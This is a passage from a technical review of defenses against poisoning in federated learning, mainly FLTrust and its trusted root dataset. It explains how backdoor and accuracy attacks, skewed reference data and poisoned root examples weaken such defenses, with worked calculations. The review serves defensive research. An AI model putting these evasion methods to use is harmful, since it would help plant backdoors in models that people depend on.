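If the honest update is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the estimated distance is 15, the client sends (−3, −4). If the distance is 5, it sends (3, 4).

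With 20% of clients malicious, the XFED attack destroyed the model under several defenses. On digits, it lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 14.1% under FLAME, which removes outlying updates. FLTrust was the only tested defense that consistently withstood XFED. Its root dataset had 100 examples drawn from the training data and balanced across classes. FLTrust did worse when Mouri and colleagues skewed the root dataset towards one class. The table shows by how many percentage points the attacks lowered accuracy. The XFED columns refer to the main version of the attack, and the last column refers to the most damaging attack in the comparison.

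| Task | Accuracy with FLTrust, no attack | Median, loss to XFED | FLTrust, loss to XFED | FLTrust, loss to worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 74.0% | 36.3 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Digits | 95.5% | 12.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Clothing, small network | 86.3% | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Clothing, larger network | 83.3% | 18.3 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Letters and digits | 71.2% | 21.6 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 26.1 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
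| Activities | 96.1% | 12.2 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| Letters and digits, 1% of clients per round | 70.8% | 14.4 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Purchases, 1% of clients per round | 74.2% | 44.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

FLTrust is well suited to this attack, which moves an update backwards along its own line and so either shortens or reverses it. FLTrust rescales a shortened update to full length, which makes it harmless, and usually gives a reversed update a trust score of zero. Other methods did the most damage to FLTrust. The loss of 12.3 points came from Min-Max, in which attackers deviate as far as they can while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. None of these attacks took FLTrust's formula into account, so an attacker who did might do more damage.

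The losses are larger than those in the original evaluation, especially when FLTrust under attack is compared with unattacked, undefended training, as Cao and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, undefended training reached 86.5% accuracy without an attacker. FLTrust reached 80.2% without an attacker and 71.4% under XFED. The total loss was 15 points, compared with the four that Cao and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and numbers of clients.

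Mouri and colleagues repeated the digit test with nine settings for the number of past rounds each attacker remembers. FLTrust's loss ranged from 1.8 to 7.5 points with no clear trend, so differences of a few points between attacks may be due to chance.

The last two rows fill part of a gap in the original evaluation. The server selected 500 of 50,000 clients in each round for the letters and digits, and 100 of 10,000 for the purchases. FLTrust was about as robust as with full participation. However, these samples are large. With 100 clients per round and 20% of the population malicious, a round will nearly always include between 10 and 30 attackers. The share would vary much more in rounds of 10 or 20 clients. Clients in these experiments still took only one training step per round.

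Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust wherever a small trusted root dataset is available. Their evidence supports this for attacks on general accuracy, the only kind they tested.

### Why a clean root dataset reveals little about a backdoor

If no root example contains a backdoor's trigger, the loss on the root dataset is almost the same whether or not the model has the backdoor, so the reference update points neither towards the backdoor nor away from it.

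Suppose a model has three parameters, and the third affects only inputs that contain the trigger. The server's reference update is (3, 4, 0). Eight honest clients also send (3, 4, 0), and two attackers send (3, 4, 2). The attackers' updates have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the reference because they match it in the first two parameters and differ only in the third. After FLTrust rescales and weights the updates, the third parameter rises by 0.35, compared with 0.40 under a plain average. FLTrust therefore removes only an eighth of the backdoor in each round, and the rest accumulates. The honest clients do not reverse it because their data, like the server's, contains no examples with the trigger.

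Zeno and the rejection rules have the same weakness, since they measure loss or error on the same clean examples. In a real network, no parameter serves only the trigger, so honest training disturbs a backdoor to some extent. In Neurotoxin, an attack described by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker tries to keep the backdoor intact through later honest updates by changing only the parameters that honest clients rarely change.

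Lavond and colleagues tested FLTrust against Neurotoxin and against a distributed attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger and the complete trigger activates the backdoor. Ten clients took part in each round. The honest ones went through their data ten times, or about 80 training steps on the two CIFAR datasets. FLTrust at best delayed the backdoor, even when only one of the ten clients was malicious.

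Lavond and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failure to the attackers' training objective, which is the ordinary loss plus a small multiple of the loss on triggered examples, so most of their update is honest training. The experiment was harsh, with the same attackers present in every round, and was meant to show the advantages of a competing defense, TAG. It also differs from the original evaluation in the attacks, the number of local steps and the number of participants, so we cannot tell which of these differences made FLTrust fail.

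A backdoor attack can fail even when the reference data contains no examples of its trigger. In the original evaluation of FLTrust, the scaling attack had almost no success on digit data divided unevenly among clients, even when 95% of clients were malicious. The amount of protection depends on the attack and on what the honest clients contribute. A study from October 2026 isolates the effect of the honest clients' contributions.

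### Fine-tuning with 1,000 retained images

*Federated Art Chase* tested FLTrust on fine-tuning, which resembles current practice more closely than training from scratch. The server first trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of drawing with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then adapted only the network's last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, over 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 images from the first stage as its root dataset.

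These are good conditions for a reference update. The server had one root example for every 13 trainable parameters, compared with fewer than one per 1,000 in the original digit test. Each client also trained on all its data in every round, about 1,200 images on average, so its update contained less random noise than a gradient from one small batch. Honest clients got average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and none scored zero, whereas more than half of the honest clients in the digit experiment by Sharma and colleagues received practically no weight.

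To create the backdoor, malicious clients added a 32-pixel white pattern to the corner of a fifth of their images and labelled those images as donuts. The table shows how often the final model classified non-donut drawings with the pattern as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Plain average | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
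| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

With three or five attackers, FLTrust reduced the success of the backdoor by a factor of eight to 12, while accuracy on ordinary drawings stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its level without an attack. It did this without excluding anyone, although malicious clients kept about half of their usual weight. The study attributes the difference to rescaling, since a plain average includes malicious updates at their full length.

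The last row shows that the root dataset gives little protection on its own. The backdoor succeeded almost as often as with no defense, even though the 1,000 images were clean and representative and the server computed the same kind of reference as before. Every update was poisoned, so FLTrust could not shift weight towards honest clients, which had protected the model in the other rows along with the limit on the length of updates.

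The good results in the middle rows may also not last. With five attackers, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, and a deployed system may train for far longer. The experiment was also easier for the defense than Lavond and colleagues' experiment, because clients could not change the network's earlier layers and so could not train them to detect the trigger. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust.

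### Rare inputs as triggers

The server could try to remove the blind spot by adding correctly labelled examples with the trigger to its root dataset. But it would have to know the trigger, and an attacker can choose any pattern of pixels.

Some backdoors need no added pattern. In the edge-case attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker picks rare but genuine inputs, such as digits in an unusual historical handwriting, and trains the model to misclassify them. Because these inputs are rare, a representative root dataset is likely to miss them. If a kind of input makes up one example in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, and a sample of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. The server could collect unusual inputs deliberately, but it would have to guess which ones the attacker had chosen, and adding more of them would make its root dataset less like the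 clients' data.

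## Experiments in which the reference data do not match the clients' data

A root dataset can be free of poison and still be a poor sample of the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this case by drawing too many of FLTrust's 100 root examples from one class. They call that class's share of the root dataset the bias probability. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 is representative. At 0.8, one class supplies 80 of the examples and the other nine share the remaining 20, and at 1.0, all 100 come from one class.

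### Too many examples of one class

Each cell below shows FLTrust's error rate without an attack, followed by its error rate under the worst of four attacks on general accuracy, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Task | Representative | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 4% / 4% | 4% / 8% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 90% | 34% / 90% |
| Digits, uneven | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 8% / 13% | 11% / 90% | 80% / 90% |
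| Clothing | 11% / 14% | 12% / 16% | 15% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% / 20% | 18% / 27% | 21% / 68% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| Activities | 4% / 5% | 6% / 6% | 6% / 9% | 7% / 48% | 48% / 48% |
| Tissue | 10% / 13% | 11% / 14% | 13% / 89% | 13% / 89% | 89% / 89% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate skew in the reference data. With a bias of up to 0.4, its error under attack rose by at most four percentage points on five of the six tasks, and by seven on CIFAR-10. At 0.6, attacks reduced accuracy on three tasks to about the level of random guessing. At 0.8, CIFAR-10 training failed even without an attacker.

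As the reference data become more biased, accuracy under attack falls well before accuracy without an attack does. On the tissue images, a bias of 0.6 raised the error from 10% to 13% without an attack, but to 89% with one. An operator who tested the system only with honest clients would see a small loss of accuracy and no sign that the defense had stopped working.

A skewed root dataset can make FLTrust worse than no defense. On the evenly divided digits at a bias of 0.6, the Krum attack, which Fang and colleagues designed for a different rule, raised FLTrust's error to 89%, while plain averaging under the same attack had an error of 10%. The attack designed against FLTrust raised the error only to 12% at this bias, so it was far from the worst case, and even the highest errors in the table may understate the possible damage. The limit on the length of updates was the only protection that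 survived. At a bias of 0.8, attackers who multiplied their updates still achieved almost nothing on the digits, because rescaling cancels the multiplication whatever the direction of the reference update.

Because the root dataset always had 100 examples, raising the bias gave one class too much influence and also left fewer examples of every other class, down to about two each at a bias of 0.8. An equally skewed set of 1,000 examples might do better.

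Mouri and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on shopping records with 100 classes, using their XFED attack. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the loss.

| Bias | Accuracy, no attack | Points lost to attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 | 65.08% |
| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 | 61.57% |
| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 | 58.25% |
| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 | 47.08% |
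| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 | 43.11% |

Here FLTrust's accuracy declined gradually and stayed far above that of plain averaging, which the attack reduced to about 7%. However, a variant of Krum that averages several updates kept 57% accuracy under the same attack without any root dataset. At a bias of 0.7 or more, the server would have done better to discard its reference data and rely on most clients being honest.

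### Three kinds of harm

To see what a skewed reference does, suppose a model has two parameters, the first affecting only inputs of class A and the second only inputs of class B. One honest client has only A examples and sends the update (1, 0), and another has only B examples and sends (0, 1). An attacker sends (1, −1), which helps with A and undoes what the model has learned about B. The reference update is (0.5, 0.5) if half of the root examples are A, and (0.8, 0.2) if 80% are.

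| Sender | Update | Trust score, 50% A | Trust score, 80% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, class A | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Honest, class B | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Attacker | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.51 |

The skewed reference does harm even without the attacker. FLTrust moves the model by (0.66, 0.16), so it learns class B a quarter as fast as class A. The attacker also has more updates to choose from, since one that scored zero against the balanced reference now scores 0.51. The honest client with class B loses most of its influence, so it cannot repair the damage. With all three clients present, the model moves by (0.64, −0.06) and gets worse at class B, although two of the clients are honest.

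Without an attack, the first harm partly corrects itself. Once the model handles class A well, the A examples produce only small gradients, and the few B examples determine the direction of the reference. This probably explains why accuracy without an attack fell so little at a bias of 0.6, and on most tasks at 0.8. This correction cannot happen if the root dataset has no B examples. The reference then shrinks towards zero as the model learns class A, and because FLTrust rescales every update to the reference's length, honest clients can hardly change the model.

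### Classes that the server has never seen

Cao and colleagues' root datasets are certain to lack whole classes only at a bias of 1.0, where nine of the ten digits are missing. At that bias, the error without an attack was 34% on the evenly divided digits and 48% on the activity data, but between 80% and 90% on the other four tasks.

In the first two tasks, every client held every class, because Cao and colleagues distributed the digits evenly and each person in the activity data performed all six activities. Any update the server accepts therefore carries information about the missing classes. In the other four tasks, each client held mostly one class, so a server that favours clients whose data resemble its own excludes most examples of the other classes.

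The shopping records fit this pattern. If the root dataset had 100 examples, as in the other XFED experiments, then at a bias of 0.9 it had only ten examples for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes were missing. The model still reached 60% accuracy, so it must have learned dozens of classes of which the server had no example. Mouri and colleagues had divided these records evenly among the clients. The tasks also differ in their models and data, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that a gap in the root dataset matters most when the missing data belong to a few clients, whose data are also the most valuable to a federation.

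### How much weight honest clients lose

Error rates over a whole test set are a poor measure of this harm. If a group supplies 2% of the test examples and the model gets all of them wrong, the overall error rises by at most two percentage points. A better measure would be the share of honest clients that get no weight, broken down by the kind of data they hold.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to counting the honest clients with unusual data that are excluded. They count honest clients with practically no weight, but do not separate those with unusual data from the rest. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) state in *KeTS* that FLTrust frequently mistakes honest clients for outliers when client data differ greatly, but they support this with accuracy figures, not a count of clients. They also point out that, with such data, excluding a single client may remove most of the examples of a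 class.

The best available figures on effects on minority groups come from Li and colleagues' evaluation of GuardFed. One of their tasks uses COMPAS, a set of court records, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They measured the gap between African-American defendants and others in how often the model correctly gave a positive prediction. They added the same correction for group imbalance to every method. The figures below are for training without attackers.

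| Method | Gap, similar clients | Gap, different clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11.8 points | 15.2 points |
| Median | 12.7 points | 19.4 points |
| FLTrust | 10.3 points | 20.0 points |
| GuardFed | 4.4 points | 4.7 points |

When clients had similar data, FLTrust treated the two groups slightly more equally than plain averaging did. When the clients' data differed, the gap between the groups was about five points wider with FLTrust than with plain averaging. The median, which uses no root dataset, widened the gap almost as much, so the likely cause is that both methods favor updates near a reference or near the middle, rather than the server's data. The server's records were a sample of the original training data, so these figures do not cover a root dataset that leaves out one group, which could make the gap larger.

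### Other ways to be unrepresentative

Bias probability changes only how often each class occurs in the root data. The root examples still come from the same pool as the clients' data, with the same kind of inputs and the same labelling. When a server collects its own data, the inputs and labelling may differ from the clients'.

The inputs in the reference data may also look different from the clients' inputs. Gangwal and colleagues distinguish clients with different mixes of labels from clients whose inputs differ within each label, as when two hospitals use different scanners. They simulate only differences in labels, as do most of the experiments described here. The activity data are an exception because they come from 30 people who move differently, but Cao and colleagues drew the reference examples from the same 30 people. A backdoor experiment by Ebron, Zhang and Yang in *Identifying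 the Truth of Global Model* gives some idea of the effect of different inputs. In each round, three of ten clients added mislabelled digits from old Swedish archives to their data. After 100 rounds, the backdoor worked about 20% of the time under FLTrust, close to the result for plain averaging. Ebron and colleagues attribute this to how much the clients' data differed, since 80% of each client's examples came from one digit.

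Differences in labelling conventions may be worse than differences in inputs. Suppose a group of banks trains a model to predict default, and the banks change their definition of default from 90 days overdue to 60. The server's root examples still use the old definition. For loans between 60 and 90 days overdue, honest banks now train the model towards "default", while the server's reference update pushes it towards "no default". The server cannot distinguish this from label flipping. If the model has already learned the loans whose labels did not change, those loans produce only small gradients, so the relabelled loans dominate the updates and honest banks may get a trust score of zero. An attacker that keeps using the old labels would get a high score.

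The same problem arises more slowly when a model is retrained for years. In all the experiments above, both the clients' data and the root dataset stay fixed during training. In practice, people who use a deployed keyboard start typing new words that the root dataset does not contain. To learn a new word, the model has to predict it more often in places where it used to predict old ones, which slightly raises the loss on root examples that contain the old words. Honest updates that teach the word therefore tend to point a little away from the reference. Over time, this mismatch affects more of what the model could learn from clients, and the server gives less weight to the clients who adopted the new words first. A test with a fixed bias could show how much mismatch FLTrust tolerates, but not how long a root dataset takes to exceed that level. That depends on how fast the clients' data change,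 and the server cannot see those data.

### Repairing the reference

The simplest fix is to collect more reference examples. Gangwal and colleagues compared FLTrust with their own method on digits, using 100 clients whose data differed greatly and class-balanced root datasets of increasing size. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 root examples to match their method, over three times as many as a client had. Cao and colleagues had found 100 sufficient, but their clients took one training step per round, whereas Gangwal and colleagues' clients went through their data five times and so drifted further apart. More examples reduce random noise in the reference, but they do not correct a skew if the added examples are skewed in the same way.

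In GuardFed, Li and colleagues instead extended the server's data with synthetic records. With different clients and no attack, GuardFed was 66.1% accurate on the court records, compared with 64.6% for FLTrust. When some malicious clients falsified the sensitive attribute and others corrupted their updates, the gap between the groups was 5.5 points for GuardFed and 21.7 for FLTrust. These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the synthetic records, because GuardFed also penalises clients whose models treat the groups differently. That penalty acts directly on the gap and probably accounts for much of the improvement.

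Synthetic records also cannot add a group that is missing from the real sample, and a small sample is likely to miss some groups. With 5,000 training records, GuardFed's 1% real sample would contain 50 people, and a group making up 2% of the population would have a 36% chance of being absent from it.

BR-DRAG keeps the root dataset but weights clients less harshly, bending each update towards the reference instead of excluding it. In the two-parameter example with 80% class A, FLTrust moved the second parameter by −0.06. BR-DRAG with c set to 0.5 would move it by +0.07, so the model would keep learning class B despite the attacker. If the root dataset had only class A, FLTrust would move the parameter by −0.29 and BR-DRAG by −0.03. Softer weighting reduces the penalty for honest clients that the server's data fail to represent, but it also leaves attackers with more influence. It works only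 as long as those honest clients can outweigh the attackers.

### Replacing the root dataset with trusted rounds

Three further methods give up reference data altogether, and each needs something else to be true. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that no attacker is active during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server does the following:

1. It compares the clients' updates to the last layer of the network, using cosine similarity.
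2. It divides the clients into two clusters and treats the denser one as normal.
3. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within that cluster, and uses only those clients' updates.

After the trusted rounds, the server accepts an update only if its similarity is within a set number of standard deviations of the recorded mean.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield against label flipping, with 50 clients and up to a quarter of them malicious. They measured how often the final model recognised the class whose labels the attackers had changed. On one set of network traffic, with five trusted rounds and 25% of clients malicious, the model trained with GShield recognised 77% of that class. The models trained with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME each recognised less than 1%. On pictures of clothing, GShield's advantage was much smaller, 92% against 81%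 to 89%. They did not compare GShield with FLTrust or test it against other attacks.

The experiment assumed a clean start, with malicious clients beginning only after the trusted rounds. An attacker that joined earlier could influence the profile. A longer trusted period did not reliably help, even though it would give the server more evidence about honest clients. With 25% malicious clients, recognition on handwritten digits fell from 98% with five trusted rounds to 88% with 15, while on a second set of network traffic it rose from 84% to 91%.

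GShield also excludes unusual clients that are honest. It assumes there are no attackers during the trusted rounds, so every client outside the denser cluster in those rounds is honest. The server still leaves these clients out of both the model and its baseline for normal behaviour. The baseline then stays fixed, so it can become outdated, just as a root dataset can.

### Replacing it with consistency

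KeTS, the method Gangwal and colleagues propose, compares each client only with its own past. An honest client with unusual data should keep sending similar updates, because its data stay the same, while an attacker that recalculates its update in every round should change direction often. The server computes the cosine S between a client's latest update and its previous one, and the distance between the two. If S is negative, the client's trust score drops to zero. Otherwise, the new score is

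old score − 0.1 × (1 − S + distance).

All clients start with a score of 1. In each round, the server looks for a gap in the distribution of scores and averages the updates of the clients above it.

With 20% of clients malicious, KeTS kept an average accuracy above 82% on digits under six attacks that recalculate updates from round to round, compared with 83.7% without an attack. It outperformed Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust under all six. The attackers could see all honest updates, but they used attacks designed to defeat other defenses.

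KeTS performs poorly against attackers who behave consistently. When malicious clients reversed their honest updates in every round, KeTS reached 30% accuracy on pictures of clothing, while FLTrust reached 65% and Krum 69%. Gangwal and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which also discards updates that disagree with a running average of past changes to the shared model. It reached 73% in the same test. To detect these consistent attacks, however, the second version assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, an assumption the first version does not need.

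Consistency is also a questionable standard for honest clients over a long period. The formula never raises a score. An honest client with S = 0.95 and a distance of 0.05 loses 0.01 per round and would reach zero after 100 rounds, when the server stops selecting it. The main experiments ran for at most 50 rounds. A sudden change in a client's data could also lead the server to drop it at once. Gangwal and colleagues found that attackers who switched to honest behaviour lost all their trust because their updates changed direction abruptly. An honest hospital that replaced its scanner might produce a similar change.

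### Replacing it with agreement among clients

Ebron and colleagues' method, FedTruth, estimates the right update from the clients' own updates. The server starts with their average and gives less weight to updates farther from it. It then computes a weighted average as its new estimate and repeats the process until the estimate settles. Suppose three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker sends 18, so the average is 6. If the server weights each update by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, the estimate falls to 3.7 and then to 2.9 on the next pass.

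With this choice of weights and ordinary distance, the procedure is a standard way to compute the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FedTruth then has the same basic requirement as other medians, and Ebron and colleagues state that it relies on most clients being reliable and diverse. Their proof of resilience adds no assurance, because the only property of FedTruth it uses is that the result is a weighted average. The same proof would apply to plain averaging, which a single attacker can control. It wrongly assumes that an attacker's update is no further from the honest updates than the honest updates are from one another.

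FedTruth performed well in many of the experiments. It reached 80% accuracy on digits when four of the ten clients in each round sent updates ten times too long, though more slowly than without attackers. In the test with archive digits, it kept the backdoor's success rate below 10%, about half the rate with FLTrust.

Ebron and colleagues designed FedTruth partly to protect clients with under-represented data, whose contributions they say clipping and trimming remove. FedTruth gives these clients some weight, but it reduces any client's weight, honest or malicious, as the client's update gets further from FedTruth's estimate of the correct update. When 95% of each client's examples came from a single digit and three of ten clients were malicious, FedTruth learned more slowly and its accuracy dropped, although it recovered within 100 rounds. Ebron and colleagues attribute this to some honest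 clients' updates being so one-sided that they distorted the estimate. Only FLTrust did better in that test, because its reference came from the server's own examples and did not depend on the clients agreeing.

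## Experiments in which the reference data are contaminated

A root dataset can be unrepresentative by accident, but it can also contain examples that someone altered on purpose. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail in the second case, and suggest having employees produce the data. *FL-OA* (2026) calls the need for a clean root dataset an obstacle to real-world use, and describes an earlier design in which a third party, rather than the server, holds the dataset. That design still requires someone to know that the examples are clean.

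Only one published study in federated learning seems to have tested contaminated reference data directly. Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG, their rule that shifts each update towards the reference, after corrupting up to 10% of a root dataset of 3,000 images with noise. Accuracy fell as the corrupted share grew, and with 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because the effects of random noise in 150 images partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's examples would all push the reference the same way. No published study seems to have tested a root dataset that contains a backdoor.

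### How a few examples can turn the reference

A small calculation shows what such a test might find. Suppose a model has two parameters, the first affecting only ordinary inputs and the second only inputs with the attacker's trigger. Each clean root example pulls the model by (1, 0). Each poisoned one has the trigger and the attacker's label, and pulls it by (0, 10). The pull is ten times as strong because the model already handles most ordinary inputs but still gets the poisoned ones "wrong", so its loss on them is large. If 5% of the root examples are poisoned, the reference update is

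0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 10) = (0.95, 0.5).

An update of (0, 1) teaches the model only the backdoor. It is at a right angle to the clean reference, so FLTrust would normally give it a trust score of 0. With the contaminated reference, (0.95, 0.5), its score rises to 0.5/1.07, or about 0.47, while the score of an honest update, (1, 0), falls from 1 to 0.88. An attacker who mixes honest training with the backdoor and sends (0.95, 0.5) gets a score of 1, so the server gives that update more weight than an honest one.

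The result depends on how many poisoned examples there are and how much influence they have. The table gives the trust score of the pure backdoor update.

| Poisoned share of root dataset | Same pull as clean examples | 10 times the pull | 50 times the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Suppose there are eight honest clients and two attackers, and 5% of the root examples are poisoned, with ten times the pull. Attackers who choose the most damaging direction can raise the backdoor parameter by about 0.18 per round, compared with 0.11 when the reference is clean. Under a plain average, with every update limited to a length of 1, they could raise it by 0.20, so the contamination removes most of the protection that the trust scores provided.

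To plant a backdoor in FLTrust, an attacker needs malicious clients as well as access to the root dataset. The server uses the reference only to weight and rescale the clients' updates, so if all ten clients send (1, 0), the backdoor parameter does not change even when the reference is contaminated. BR-DRAG mixes the reference into the clients' updates, so a contaminated reference can plant a backdoor without malicious clients. With c set to 0.5, it would raise the backdoor parameter by about 0.03 per round even if all ten clients were honest.

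Mixing in the server's own update can help when the root data are clean. In *When Does Trust Help?*, removing this step from the study's own defense raised the backdoor's average success rate from 49% to 71%, although results varied widely between runs. A defense that benefits this much from clean reference data could also lose more of its protection if those data are poisoned.

Contamination would affect other rules differently. If 5% of the server's images were poisoned, about 19% of Zeno's four-image samples would include at least one, and in those rounds an update that teaches the backdoor could outrank honest ones. TAG excludes a client if its model's outputs shift too far compared with those of a model trained on the server's data. Poisoned data would shift the server's model towards the attacker's class. If that model's largest shift rose from 0.1 to 0.2, a cut-off of twice that shift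 would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and a malicious client with a shift of 0.31 would no longer be excluded.

### Evidence from centralised training

The closest controlled evidence comes from ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. Many defenses against poisoning in that setting also need a small set of clean examples, called a base set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned examples into the base sets of five such defenses. The last column of the table gives the result of random guessing for the first two defenses and of using no defense for the others.

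| Defense | Measure | Clean base set | Poisoned examples added | Contaminated base set | Guessing or no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | Share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | Detection score (AUC) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | Backdoor success afterwards | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
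| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | Backdoor success afterwards | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | Accuracy | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The defenses differ greatly in their sensitivity to contaminated reference data. One poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing, while MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit with a fifth of its base set mislabelled. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some base images and retrain the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues explain that I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned examples can more easily outweigh the retraining.

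*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as a collapse of all five defenses at less than 1% contamination. That overstates them, because only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, and Neural Cleanse still helped at 3% and MW-Net at 20%.

The percentages do not transfer to a root dataset, because FLTrust uses its examples differently. Its reference is an average over the root examples, so in the calculation above its direction changed gradually as contamination increased. When 1% of the examples were contaminated and each had ten times the pull of a clean one, the backdoor update scored only 0.10. But the server computes a new reference in every round, so even a small error can add up over hundreds of rounds. As in these experiments, poisoned reference examples can make the defense treat the attack as normal, provided that they match the attack. Root examples with one trigger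 would do little to help clients that were planting a different one, so the attacker has to coordinate the root examples with the clients' updates.

### Whether people or software can find the poison

A server with only 100 root examples could have people check them all. Zeng and colleagues tested this kind of checking with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three annotators checked each set, judging whether every image was clean and matched its label.

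The annotators missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, and 11% when it changed both labels and images. When it changed only the images and left the labels correct, they missed over 86%. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%, so the annotators did little better than chance against this last attack.

The people checking the images also rejected 9% of the clean ones. At these rates, checking a set in which 10% of the images had been subtly altered would reduce the poisoned share only to about 9.5%. If the attack also changed labels, the share would fall to about 1.3%, still more than the single image in 100 that disabled the frequency detector. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger images.

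Poisoned examples that people miss may also do less damage in a root dataset. The calculation above assumed that poisoned examples have a strong influence because the model gets them wrong. An altered image with a correct label probably produces a smaller loss and so has less influence.

Automated screening was no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tested five methods that score how unusual each image is, using each to select the 100 most normal-looking images per class. The results varied widely between attacks and were often worse than random selection. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and selects the images closest to it. When an attack had altered 10% of the dog pictures, all 100 that this method selected were poisoned. Xiao and colleagues built their root dataset from a pool they had screened with outlier filtering and a tool for finding label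 errors. Zeng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect such screening to stop a well-hidden attack.

### Sifting out a clean subset

A root dataset needs only a few hundred clean examples, and finding those is easier than finding every poisoned one. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find clean examples. It relies on the fact that a model trained on clean data usually does badly on poisoned data, whose labels or features differ from what the model has learned.

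1. A small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the model's loss on that example.
2. The method trains the model on the weighted examples and adjusts the small network so that the model does as badly as possible on the examples with low weights.
3. It repeats the process several times from different random starts, then scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images and averages the weights.
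4. It selects the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

Under all 12 attacks tested, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned. It did equally well on three subsets of ImageNet. The defenses worked about as well with base sets chosen this way as with clean ones. I-BAU, for example, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10.65%.

This 100% precision requires that fewer than half of the examples in each class be poisoned, so the method brings back an honest-majority assumption, this time about data. The assumption may be least safe for rare classes, where one source could supply most of the examples. Meta-Sift is also reliable only when it selects at most about 5% of the data, so a server that wants 100 root examples should collect at least 2,000. Because the method favors examples that the model handles consistently, it probably passes over unusual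 ones, so the root dataset could be clean but unrepresentative.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own method by adding noise designed to earn the poisoned images high weights. In one version, they used the sifting networks themselves to design the noise. None of these images reached the top 1,000. No successful attack on Meta-Sift seems to have been published since, but that may only be because few people have tried.

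*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) objects that using Meta-Sift to identify poisoned data requires knowing what share is poisoned or guessing a threshold. This requirement matters less for a root dataset, because the server can keep only the top-ranked few per cent of samples.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examines the common practice of retraining only the last layers of an existing network. Several poison detectors failed in this setting even with a clean base set, because clean and poisoned examples look more alike when the earlier layers are fixed. The paper's sifting method selects examples whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. Like Meta-Sift, it assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in each class.

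Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares each training image with a small set that experts have verified as either clean or poisoned. Against three attacks that alter images without adding a trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 while discarding less than 2% of the data. If a server drew 100 root examples at random from the training set, the chance of including a poisoned image would be about 63% before this cleaning and 4% after it. To use SAGE, the server would need some confirmed examples of the attack, which it may have only after an earlier incident.

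### Poison that seems harmless on its own

A server might instead train a test model on its root data and check whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how this test can miss a backdoor, because poisoned data that have little effect on their own can create one when someone adds clean data of the same kind.

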